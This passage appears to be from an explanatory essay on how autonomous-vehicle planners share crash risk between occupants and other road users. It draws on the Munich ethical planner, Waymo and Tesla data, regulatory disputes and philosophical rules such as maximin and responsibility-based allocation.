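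The equality term can make the planner favour a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose that on a third path the occupant's risk is 3, higher than on the first path, and the cyclist's is still 6. If the average and the difference have equal weights, the risk terms add up to 7.5 for this path and 8.5 for the first, so they favour the third path. This can happen whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, however many road users there are, because making the safest person less safe narrows the gaps by more than it raises the average. The terms for comfort and travel time may rule out such a path in practice, but the risk terms alone do not.

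The worst-harm term needs its exponent because harms are much larger numbers than risks. Without it, a harm of 0.6 would far outweigh risks of a few ten-thousandths. Raising harms to the tenth power reduces 0.6 to 0.006, but it also reduces 0.3 to 0.000006. Halving the harm thus cuts the term about a thousandfold, so moderate injuries barely affect it. Besides correcting for scale, the exponent determines how bad an injury must be before the term has much effect.

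Responsibility is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Geisslinger and colleagues assign it on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area each person could reach both physically and legally, and a collision outside that area may be the person's own responsibility. The second is the danger a vehicle's mass poses, which gives every motorised road user a small r even when its driver does nothing wrong. The third is how much room a road user had to act differently, so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible for the collision. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing mortal danger.

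They keep r below 1 so that the planner always gives some weight to each person's risk, and they intend that endangering a responsible person for no benefit should never lower the cost. The preprint's formula does not guarantee this, because J_B divides each person's risk by the number of road users but J_R does not. With ten road users, J_B would add a tenth of a responsible cyclist's risk while J_R could subtract half of it, so the cost would fall as the cyclist's risk rose. Dividing J_R by the same number, as in the example above, solves the problem.

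The formula treats the self-driving car as one road user among the rest and has no term that gives its occupants special protection. The car's small r for being motorised counts slightly against it. The formula counts road users rather than people, so a car with four people in it counts the same as one cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues provide a way to state an ethics setting precisely, but they do not recommend values for the weights or for the maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should agree on.

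### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. The "selfish" planner minimised only the self-driving car's own risk, and the "standard" planner did not consider risk at all. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous.

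Most of the risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everybody, compared with the standard one. The self-driving car had about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but third parties had much lower risks, especially vulnerable road users. Switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one reduced the risk to vulnerable road users by more than it increased the risk to the car. Vulnerable road users still had higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision would do them more harm.

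This result is encouraging because it suggests that software can protect cyclists without much added risk to passengers. But the comparison relies on the same risk estimates that the ethical planner was designed to reduce, so its good score partly shows that the optimisation worked. The collisions in the simulations are a more independent check, and total harm to vulnerable road users in them was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of accidents. Either explanation is plausible, but until somebody runs a larger test, the large benefit for vulnerable road users has been shown only in estimated risk.

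The simulated traffic also followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car, whereas a real driver might brake when a car cuts in. Because of this, Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test. They weighted the remaining principles equally as an example, without claiming that equal weights were right. The results therefore describe one setting of the planner without the responsibility term, its most contestable part, and another setting could divide the risk quite differently.

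### Risk from other people's point of view

The Munich planner estimates every risk from the self-driving car's point of view. In February 2026, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues argued in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the same encounter can carry a different risk for each party. Their main example is a self-driving car that overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and pulls in ahead of it. The self-driving car has measured the gap and planned its path, so the manoeuvre is safe from its point of view. The people in the slower vehicle have not seen the car coming, so the manoeuvre may seem dangerous to them.

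The risks can differ because one party would suffer more in a collision or knows less about what the other will do. The Munich planner accounts for the difference in harm, since its formula gives a pedestrian more than twenty times the car's change in speed. It does not account for the difference in knowledge, because it uses only the car's predictions of other people and not how well those people could predict the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for ignoring both differences, but they are right only about knowledge. They also cite Kirchmair and Paulo's earlier objection that the planner's ethical principles can directly oppose each other, as the equality and average terms do in the example above.

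One planner calculates two risk costs. The egoistic cost, J_e, is the risk to the self-driving car as the car estimates it. The altruistic cost, J_a, is the average risk to the others, as each of them would estimate it. The collective cost is the mean, (J_e + J_a)/2. At each moment, the planner finds the series of steering and speed commands that best balances the chosen risk cost against staying on its route at its intended speed. It carries out the first command and then recalculates.

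The planner estimates the others' view by assuming that they expect the car to do roughly what it plans to do, with some uncertainty. Models that could measure this uncertainty are still at an early stage, so the researchers set it by hand at a low, moderate or high level, the same for everyone in a scene. They ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in which traffic merges, and 65 from recordings of a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other costs, once per level of uncertainty, for a total of 4,781 runs.

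The choice of cost changed how the car drove. In one scenario, the car had to turn left at a T-junction with traffic approaching. With the egoistic cost, it turned before another vehicle reached the junction, but with the collective or altruistic cost, it stopped and let that vehicle pass. In a merging scenario with the collective cost, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the others' uncertainty about the car was low. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

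Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Overall risk was the same or lower. The car lost hardly any time, covering an average of about 52 metres at the T-junctions, compared with 52.3 under the egoistic planner. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk, often without making others much safer than the collective planner did, and the car covered only 46 to 51 metres at the T-junctions.

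These percentages may not measure the risk of injury. If the self-driving car correctly predicts that it will clear the other vehicle, the other driver's uncertainty makes a collision more likely only if the driver takes fright and brakes or swerves. The simulations could not test this because, as in the Munich ones, the other traffic never reacted. The study therefore shows that a planner can reduce the risk that others would perceive, according to a model of their perception, but not that fewer people would be hurt. Sparing people a fright may be worth a small risk to the passengers, but preventing injuries is a stronger reason to accept that risk. None of the three groups of scenarios centres on cyclists or pedestrians, for whom the difference in harm is greatest.

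Tolksdorf and colleagues think the collective planner behaves similarly to human drivers, who take on some risk to benefit others. They base this on a study by Krügel and Uhl, whose participants were willing to accept some risk for the sake of other road users. That study measured stated preferences, though, and people may accept less risk for others when they actually drive.

The three cost functions differ only in the value of w in the formula w J_e + (1 − w) J_a, which is 1 for the egoistic planner, 0.5 for the collective planner and 0 for the altruistic planner. This w works like a passenger weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the occupant's life counts, with the remainder going to third parties. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 considerably reduced the estimated risk to other road users and slightly raised the risk to occupants. Lowering it further to 0 raised the occupants' risk far more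 and reduced the risk to others only a little. Tolksdorf and colleagues tried no values in between, so a weight of 0.6 or 0.4 might have produced a better trade-off than 0.5.

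## What trade-offs do the cars now on the road make?

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety executive at Mercedes-Benz, told an interviewer at the Paris Motor Show that if a self-driving car could be sure of preventing only one death, it should "save the one in the car". Fortune (2016) took this to mean that the company's future cars would protect their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. According to The Register (2016), von Hugo added that 99% of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations.

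Mercedes soon withdrew the answer. It told Jalopnik, a car news site, that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the parent company, Daimler, said neither software nor its programmers had any right to judge whose life is worth more. Daimler said it was working to avoid dilemmas completely, for instance with a "risk-avoiding operating strategy".

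Von Hugo's remark is partly about certainty, and read that way it is less selfish than it sounds. Suppose that staying on course has a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian and would not harm the passenger, while swerving into a wall has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and a 20% chance of killing somebody else. A car that counts everyone equally would stay on course, because staying leads to 0.6 expected deaths and swerving leads to 0.7. But seat belts and airbags often make hitting a wall much less deadly. If the passenger's chance of dying is only 10%, swerving leads to 0.3 expected deaths, and the car would stay on course only if it counted the passenger's life more than four times as much as the pedestrian's. Uncertainty therefore can't justify a general rule of saving the person in the car.

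Daimler's correction leaves the everyday question open, because a strategy of avoiding risk still needs some answer to whose risk the car avoids first.

Waymo now describes its goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Before it releases software, the company breaks down the hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them. On its safety page, Waymo reports crash results but does not specify how to weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, is no more specific: the car "reacts to pedestrians, cyclists, and other vehicles". Readers of either document have to infer the trade-off from how the cars drive and whom they injure.

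### Who gets hurt in Waymo's crashes

Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They exclude freeways. The company compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The totals in the first row below are calculated from its published rates.

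| Crashes in which somebody was injured | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

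Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected total of about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

The differences between pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists may be due to chance. If the expected numbers are exactly right, counts this small are consistent with true reductions of 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists, and these ranges overlap heavily. The data are still good evidence that all three groups are much safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers.

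The table has no row for occupants because Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone, inside or outside its car. It chose this measure to avoid overlooking people outside. The federal crash reports it relies on also record only the worst injury, so nobody can use them to count injured passengers. The nearest substitute is how often an airbag deploys in the Waymo car itself, which is 0.05 times per million miles, 95% less than the 1.06 for human-driven cars.

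Airbag deployment is an imperfect measure of passenger injury because front airbags usually don't deploy when a car is hit from behind, though such a crash can still injure people's necks. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The airbag figure may therefore overstate how much safer Waymo's passengers are.

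### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only the data on passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, then makes three adjustments.

1. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo knows only its own cars' mileage, so the second rate is the fair comparison. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
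2. It corrects for crashes that people never report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly, but makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal: the adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

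The second adjustment is the easiest to challenge, because the share of crashes that go unreported may differ from city to city. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,023 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Waymo also can't use the mileage data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. Some Waymo cars travel with no passenger to injure, but the company replies that its injury measure includes people outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. This is a fair defence of the overall result. Empty cars would still make any future figure for occupants alone look better, because they lower the number of injured passengers per mile without making passengers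 any safer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) was more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, pointing out that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The two percentages measure different things and shouldn't be compared with each other, but both favour Waymo.

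### Safer for everyone, at whose expense?

A car can be safer than human drivers for every group and still favour one group over another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 vehicle occupants and 100 cyclists a year. Over the same distance, a fleet of self-driving cars would injure 10 occupants and 20 cyclists with one version of its software, or 15 occupants and 10 cyclists with another. Both versions cut injuries in both groups by at least 80%, so the company could advertise either as a benefit to everyone. But choosing the first version over the second spares five occupants and injures ten more cyclists. A comparison between the chosen version and human drivers can't show this trade-off, because it leaves out the other version.

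Most of the improvement in safety probably has little to do with trade-offs. Software doesn't drink, look at a phone or get tired, which helps people both inside and outside the car. How much each group gains also depends on how many of the crashes that injure that group the car can prevent. For example, a car can stop at every red light, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The crash totals fit two explanations of the rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars might brake so readily for pedestrians that vehicles behind sometimes hit them, which would move risk from pedestrians to the people in both vehicles. Or other drivers might run into Waymo's cars about as often as they run into anyone else's, while the cars avoid most other kinds of crash. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know which vehicle struck which, how hard the Waymo car was braking and why. Measuring how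 the cars balance their passengers' safety against other people's would take a further step, such as replaying the same encounters in simulation with a different weight on the passengers' safety.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla lets the driver adjust risk directly, though it presents this as a choice of driving style. In the United States, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has five speed profiles. Sloth, the default, drives under the speed limit. Chill stays in slower lanes and rarely changes lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, and Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often. Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes even more often. The car saves the driver's choice for the next trip.

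A software update in autumn 2025 introduced the Sloth and Mad Max driving profiles. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, more assertive profiles got higher maximum speeds, and the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now switched between profiles instead of setting a precise margin over the speed limit. Drivers therefore choose a named profile rather than a number, which makes it harder to know how much extra speed they have asked for.

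A small difference in speed can matter a great deal to a pedestrian. If two cars brake at 8 m/s² from the same point, one from 50 km/h and the other from 55, the faster car is still moving at about 23 km/h where the slower one stops. Over a 10 km trip, the higher speed saves the car's occupants at most 65 seconds. A pedestrian hit by the car would bear most of the harm and gain none of that time.

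Following distance involves a similar trade-off. Cutting the gap from two seconds to one at 100 km/h removes 28 metres, and the people in the vehicle ahead share the added danger without having chosen it. Tesla's current manual describes the profiles only by speed and lane changes. InsideEVs reported that in an earlier test version, the Chill profile kept a larger following distance, while the two bolder profiles allowed illegal rolling stops. Ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control have long let drivers choose the gap too.

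These settings differ from the one philosophers discuss, which would determine how much weight the car gives to its passengers' safety relative to other people's. Someone who selects Mad Max is mostly putting time ahead of safety, including their own, not asking the car to protect them at a cyclist's expense. But the choice still changes other people's risk, so users already have limited control over that risk, whether or not they should.

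### The regulators' answers

In October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that Mad Max could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. The agency said the driver is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 reports of traffic violations with the system in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports cover the system as a whole, so Mad Max's effect can't be isolated from them. Tesla still listed the profile in an August 2026 version of its manual. The Driven found only the other four profiles when it tried the new software in Australia in June.

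European Teslas have no such profiles. Drivers there can set a "Speed Offset", a percentage by which the car may exceed the limit, and a separate function adapts the car's speed to surrounding traffic. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, describes the second function as a response to uncertain or inaccurate readings of the speed limit. Tesla described it more broadly in *Article 39*, its request for an exemption from EU rules, asking that the car sometimes be allowed to drive at a speed suited to the traffic, even above the limit it has detected. One argument for this is safety, since a car much slower than those around it can provoke risky overtaking. But that argument supports a function that responds to traffic better than it supports an offset the driver sets in advance.

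The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026, and several countries followed. Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed the ability to speed, Claims Journal reported in *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Danish and Estonian officials answered that the driver remains responsible, which is also Tesla's position. In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a campaign group, called on the EU to reject both speed functions. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that member states may vote on 15 December on the system, which Tesla has renamed "Tesla Assisted Driving". If they refuse approval, the national permissions based on the Dutch one would lapse as well.

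Making the driver responsible settles who is to blame after a crash, but it does not reduce the speed at which the car hits a pedestrian.

### Bolder robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take that responsibility. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. A Mad Max user personally makes the choice to speed. If the allegation is true, Tesla has made that choice for its robotaxi passengers, in zones where the people outside the car are children.

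Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the speed limit, but a car can become more assertive without speeding. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had been making its cars more assertive so they could cope with busy San Francisco streets. This change might raise or lower risk. A car that takes a smaller gap at a junction forces other people to brake, while one that hesitates too long may confuse them or tempt the driver behind to pass.

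It would take a long time to see from Waymo's published totals which effect was larger, because they combine every software version since driverless service began. If bolder software had covered the latest tenth of the miles and doubled the rate of pedestrian injuries, it would have added, on average, 0.7 crashes to a total of seven. Both the totals and the human benchmark also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the vehicle being studied. If a cyclist swerved to avoid a robotaxi and fell without touching it, the comparison would not include the injury.

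## Which way of sharing the risk is fair?

Crash totals and speed profiles give us some evidence of how a car shares risk between its occupants and third parties, but not of how it should. Philosophers have defended several rules for sharing risk, and a car can take a different path depending on which rule it follows, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose a car in an emergency must pass a cyclist on one of two paths. On path A, the occupant has a 0.02 chance of dying and the cyclist has a 0.10 chance. On path B, the occupant's chance is 0.07 and the cyclist's is 0.06. Death is the only harm at stake, so each person's risk is their chance of dying. These invented numbers are far higher than the risks of ordinary traffic, but dividing them all by ten thousand would not change which path each rule favours.

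| Rule | Path A | Path B | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant priority (occupant's risk) | 0.02 | 0.07 | A |
| Least total harm (sum of both risks) | 0.12 | 0.13 | A |
| Equality (difference between the risks) | 0.08 | 0.01 | B |
| Maximin (the higher of the two risks) | 0.10 | 0.07 | B |
| Responsibility, if the cyclist is at fault (cyclist's risk halved) | 0.07 | 0.10 | A |
| Responsibility, because the car brings the danger (occupant's risk halved) | 0.11 | 0.095 | B |

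The two totals are so close that a modest change in the moral weight given to each person's risk changes the car's path. If the occupant's risk counts for less than four-fifths as much as the cyclist's, B has the lower weighted total. The table leaves out rights-based limits on turning danger towards bystanders, because those limits depend on where the car was heading and who was already in its way.

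### Protecting the occupants first

One argument for putting occupants first is that a company has taken on a duty to its passengers that it does not owe to strangers. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, grant that this makes some commercial sense, since passengers are the likely customers, but they find it ethically troubling. A car can also collect data about its passengers more easily than about people outside, so a company that followed this reasoning might keep improving passengers' safety and neglect everyone else's.

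A company can make most products safer for the buyer without making them more dangerous for other people, so fulfilling its duty to customers usually harms nobody. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, points out that vehicles can be an exception. Better airbags protect the occupant without endangering the cyclist, but choosing path A over path B protects the occupant partly by endangering the cyclist. The company still has a duty to the cyclist, who never agreed to its promise to passengers.

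Defenders of giving occupants priority can reply that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside but do more damage to smaller cars, and that hardly anyone calls this wrong. Berkey answers that selling SUVs is troubling too, and that people overlook it because no single company could change much by refusing to make them. It is inconsistent to accept SUVs and object to software that favors occupants, but people could resolve this by objecting to both instead of accepting both.

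Another defence of biased self-driving cars is that they might be so much safer than human drivers that everyone gains. Berkey would accept them if the only alternative were to keep human drivers, but doubts that it is, because buyers could learn that an impartial self-driving car would also be much safer for them than driving themselves. This reply is much weaker if buyers would still refuse impartial cars.

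The argument from self-preservation relies on the view, held by most people, that nobody has to die to save a stranger. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) note in *The Ethical Knob* that a human driver who stays on course and kills a pedestrian, because swerving would be fatal to the driver, may be able to plead necessity. This defence generally requires that the driver did not voluntarily cause the danger, could not otherwise avoid it, and did harm proportionate to it.

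This permission is harder to extend to software. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a careful driver, Sherry, whose car goes out of control and heads for a man sunbathing in a park. She can save him only by steering into a ravine. Kauppinen leaves open whether Sherry may refuse, but argues that a programmer could not refuse on her behalf, because the programmer's own life is not in danger and the programmer should be neutral between her and the man. She also could not claim the permission by choosing protective software in advance, because at that point impartial software would expose her to only a minute chance of dying, a much smaller burden than near-certain death.

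A rule that favoured passengers would likewise add only a minute chance of dying for each pedestrian, so neither group can complain in advance that the other's preferred rule requires them to sacrifice their lives. Self-preservation therefore gives no reason to favour passengers when the rule is chosen years before a crash.

The strength of the priority also matters. A car that always put its occupant first would take path A even if this made the cyclist's death certain. Contissa and colleagues consider a less extreme car, which gives its passenger a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian 0.05. If going straight would certainly kill the pedestrian and swerving had a 10% chance of killing the passenger, the weighted risks would be 0.05 and 0.095, so the car would go straight and kill the pedestrian. They doubt that the law would accept this. A slight preference for occupants would produce fewer such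 results, but it would still need a justification, and neither the duty to customers nor self-preservation is a good one.

### Causing the least total harm

The rule of least total harm counts everyone's life equally. The best argument for it appeals to self-interest. Suppose people had to choose a rule for all cars without knowing whether they would be the occupant or the cyclist in a future crash. If each position were equally likely, a person's chance of dying would be the total risk divided by the number of people. In the case above, that chance is 0.06 on path A and 0.065 on path B. Even someone who cared only about their own survival would therefore choose the rule with the lowest total risk.

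The economist John Harsanyi used this reasoning to defend utilitarianism, and Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied it to cars. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, object that it would also justify the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Fewer people die overall, and everyone is more likely to be saved than killed, yet most people find the scheme monstrous. If the reasoning behind the crash rule also supports this lottery, it must be missing something.

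A defender of least harm could reply that the lottery involves healthy people who were in no danger, whereas a car chooses among people already in danger. But some people a car could hit are not already in danger, and anyone who makes this reply accepts that the difference matters. Gogoll and Müller left open whether the car should count harm to pedestrians when minimising harm. Hübner and White answer that an argument from self-interest cannot exclude bystanders on principle, since anyone might become one.

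Adding up harms causes a separate problem when they differ greatly in seriousness. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or risk setting off a rockslide that would crush a thousand parked cars but hurt nobody. If the driver added up all the harms, a large enough repair bill would outweigh the arm injury, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rockslide. Under Kauppinen's amended rule, the driver adds up only harms that are serious enough relative to the worst harm at stake.

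For software, this might mean sorting harms into five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property, and dealing with the most serious class first. The car would minimise disabling injuries only once the chance of killing someone was negligible. If only a zero chance counted as negligible, the car would accept any number of disabling injuries to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. This version of least harm therefore still requires someone to decide what chance is negligible, which means weighing one class of harm against another.

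### Equal shares of the danger

Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, focuses on the years when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers swerves around an animal into the path of a self-driving car on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and, if he survives, a 50% chance of a serious injury. A car that put its occupant first would stay in its lane, resulting in about 28 expected deaths.

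Berkey worries more about who would be riding in such cars. Self-driving cars may at first be luxuries, while poorer people keep driving ordinary ones. Berkey imagines that cars programmed to favour their occupants have 70% fewer accidents, and that when they collide with human-driven vehicles, the people in the human-driven vehicles die five times as often. If the programming caused most of this gap, and income largely determined who rode in which kind of car, the rich would in effect be buying safety by putting the poor at greater risk.

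That argument is weaker where anyone can hire a driverless taxi for one trip. Berkey anticipated this, but expected that taking such taxis everywhere would, for a time, cost more than running an ordinary car. The strength of the argument therefore depends on fares. Berkey also grants that if everybody could afford the safer vehicle, people who chose to keep driving could fairly bear more of the risk.

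The bus case counts heavily against occupant priority, but it does not support equality over least total harm, since the car would hit the wall under both rules. The two rules give different answers in the cyclist case, where path B has more equal risks but a higher total. Berkey thinks companies should share risks as equally as possible unless there is a morally compelling reason not to, and treats reducing total harm as such a reason. On that basis alone, Berkey's principle favours path A.

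Berkey ranks harm reduction first partly to avoid the "levelling-down" objection, which is that equality alone can favour making one person less safe without making anyone safer. Ranking harm reduction first prevents this. The objection also applies to the equality term in the Munich planner.

Berkey also argues that the two aims seldom conflict in the long run. Nobody knows in advance which vehicle they will be in when a crash is about to happen, so minimising total harm gives everyone roughly the same risk over time. Exceptions include a person who only drives along a cliff road in one direction. A much larger exception is someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a self-driving car. If every car takes path A, the cyclist always bears the 0.10 risk, so the risks never even out.

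Berkey's reason for protecting cyclists and pedestrians is based on responsibility rather than equality. People who choose to travel by car expose others to serious danger, whereas cyclists expose others to fairly little and pedestrians to none. Berkey finds it plausible that those who introduce the danger for their own benefit should bear more of it, which could justify path B.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

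The philosopher Derek Leben applied maximin to crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), drawing on the American political philosopher John Rawls. The software estimates each person's chance of survival on each path, finds the lowest chance on each, and chooses the path where that lowest chance is highest. In the cyclist case, the lowest chance is 0.90 on path A and 0.93 on path B, so the car takes B. If two paths tie, the software can compare the second-lowest chances, and so on.

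The argument for this rule also starts from people who do not know who they will be. Rawls called this the original position, and thought that people in it would guard against the worst outcome instead of choosing by probability. Leben's later book, *Ethics for Robots*, argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, and that engineers should aim for a good solution instead of imitating people's moral psychology. Maximin is appealing as a basis for cooperation because, if someone faces a high risk on the path it selects, someone would face a risk at least as high on every other path. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) called Leben's proposal "eminently feasible".

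Contissa and colleagues offer a counterexample to maximin. If a car goes straight, it has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian. If it swerves, each of three passers-by has a 0.6 chance of dying. Under maximin the car swerves, because 0.6 is lower than 0.9, but this doubles the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Maximin is meant to appeal to self-interested people, yet swerving also doubles the risk to someone equally likely to be any of the four people, from a 0.225 chance of dying to 0.45 (which the paper rounds to 0.5).

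Contissa and colleagues trace the problem to treating a chance of death as a degree of harm. A person who dies after facing a 0.6 risk is no better off than one who dies after facing a 0.9 risk. They find maximin somewhat more plausible when the injuries are certain but differ in severity. Suppose going straight would paralyse both of one pedestrian's legs, a harm they put at 0.6, while swerving would paralyse one leg of each of three passers-by, a harm of 0.3 per person. Maximin favours swerving because nobody then suffers the worse injury, even though the total harm is greater, at 0.9 against 0.6. Contissa and colleagues call even this conclusion very debatable.

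One possible defense of maximin is that the counterexample relies on Harsanyi's assumption that people treat every position as equally likely. Rawls denied people in the original position any such probabilities, so they could not calculate the 0.225 or the 0.45. This defense is faithful to Rawls but awkward for Leben, whose algorithm uses everyone's chances of survival. It seems arbitrary to tell people those chances while hiding how many people are in each position.

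The defender could instead give up the gamble and compare people's complaints one by one, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon does. The pedestrian can object to a 0.9 risk, while no passer-by can object to more than 0.6, because no single person bears the total of 1.8 expected deaths. This explains why someone might reasonably swerve, but it also makes the number of passers-by irrelevant. The car would still swerve if thirty passers-by each faced a 0.6 risk, leading to 18 expected deaths instead of 0.9. Few people would accept that, so the defender needs some point at which the number of people at risk outweighs the strongest individual complaint.

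A third answer is to apply maximin to each person's risk over a lifetime, not to each crash. If people are equally likely to be in any of the four positions, a policy of going straight gives everyone the lower risk, including whoever is worst off. A defender of maximin can then agree with Contissa and colleagues about the case. But the rule would no longer apply to one crash at a time, as Leben designed it to. It would also treat people who never change positions, such as lifelong cyclists, differently from people who do.

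Keeling also rejected Leben's answer, in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Maximin is hard to defend as a rule for every crash, because some crashes have many people on one side. It is easier to defend in the cyclist case, where path B cuts the highest risk from 0.10 to 0.07 and raises the average only from 0.06 to 0.065. Many people would think that trade-off fair, which suggests giving extra weight to the worst-off person's risk without making it the only consideration.

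### Who created the danger

None of the rules so far depends on how the danger arose. The Ethics Centre gives the example of a driver who plays "chicken" with a self-driving car by driving straight at it on the wrong side of the road. If the car simply minimised harm, it might endanger its own passengers to save the person threatening them.

Kauppinen uses two stories to argue for considering responsibility. In the first, three drunk men racing home from a party leap over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. In the second, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners off the course, so they jump over a barrier into the path of a car, and the driver can avoid them only by hitting one pedestrian. Each driver can save three people by endangering one. Kauppinen thinks that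 the truck driver must not turn towards Sven, but that the car driver should turn towards the pedestrian.

The difference is that the men from the party are responsible for the danger and the runners are not. For Kauppinen, a person is at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation if three conditions hold:

- The person could have known that the action carried a real risk of creating such a situation.
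- The person could have done something else without unreasonable cost.
- The person acted voluntarily.

The runners fail the first condition. If the men from the party had been running from a terrorist attack, they would have failed the second. Someone who meets all three conditions becomes liable, which means that they lose the right not to bear the risk, but not that they deserve to be hurt. Kauppinen argues that when risk can be moved, it should normally go to liable people in proportion to their responsibility. According to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the trolley problem, likewise holds that people in real crashes, unlike those in trolley cases, may not be equally innocent.

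Kauppinen then applies the test to the car's user. Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good order, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel by car, knowing that cars sometimes endanger people, while Janey's sunbathing posed no appreciable danger. Jerry is therefore slightly liable and Janey is not, so the car should by default put more of the risk on him.

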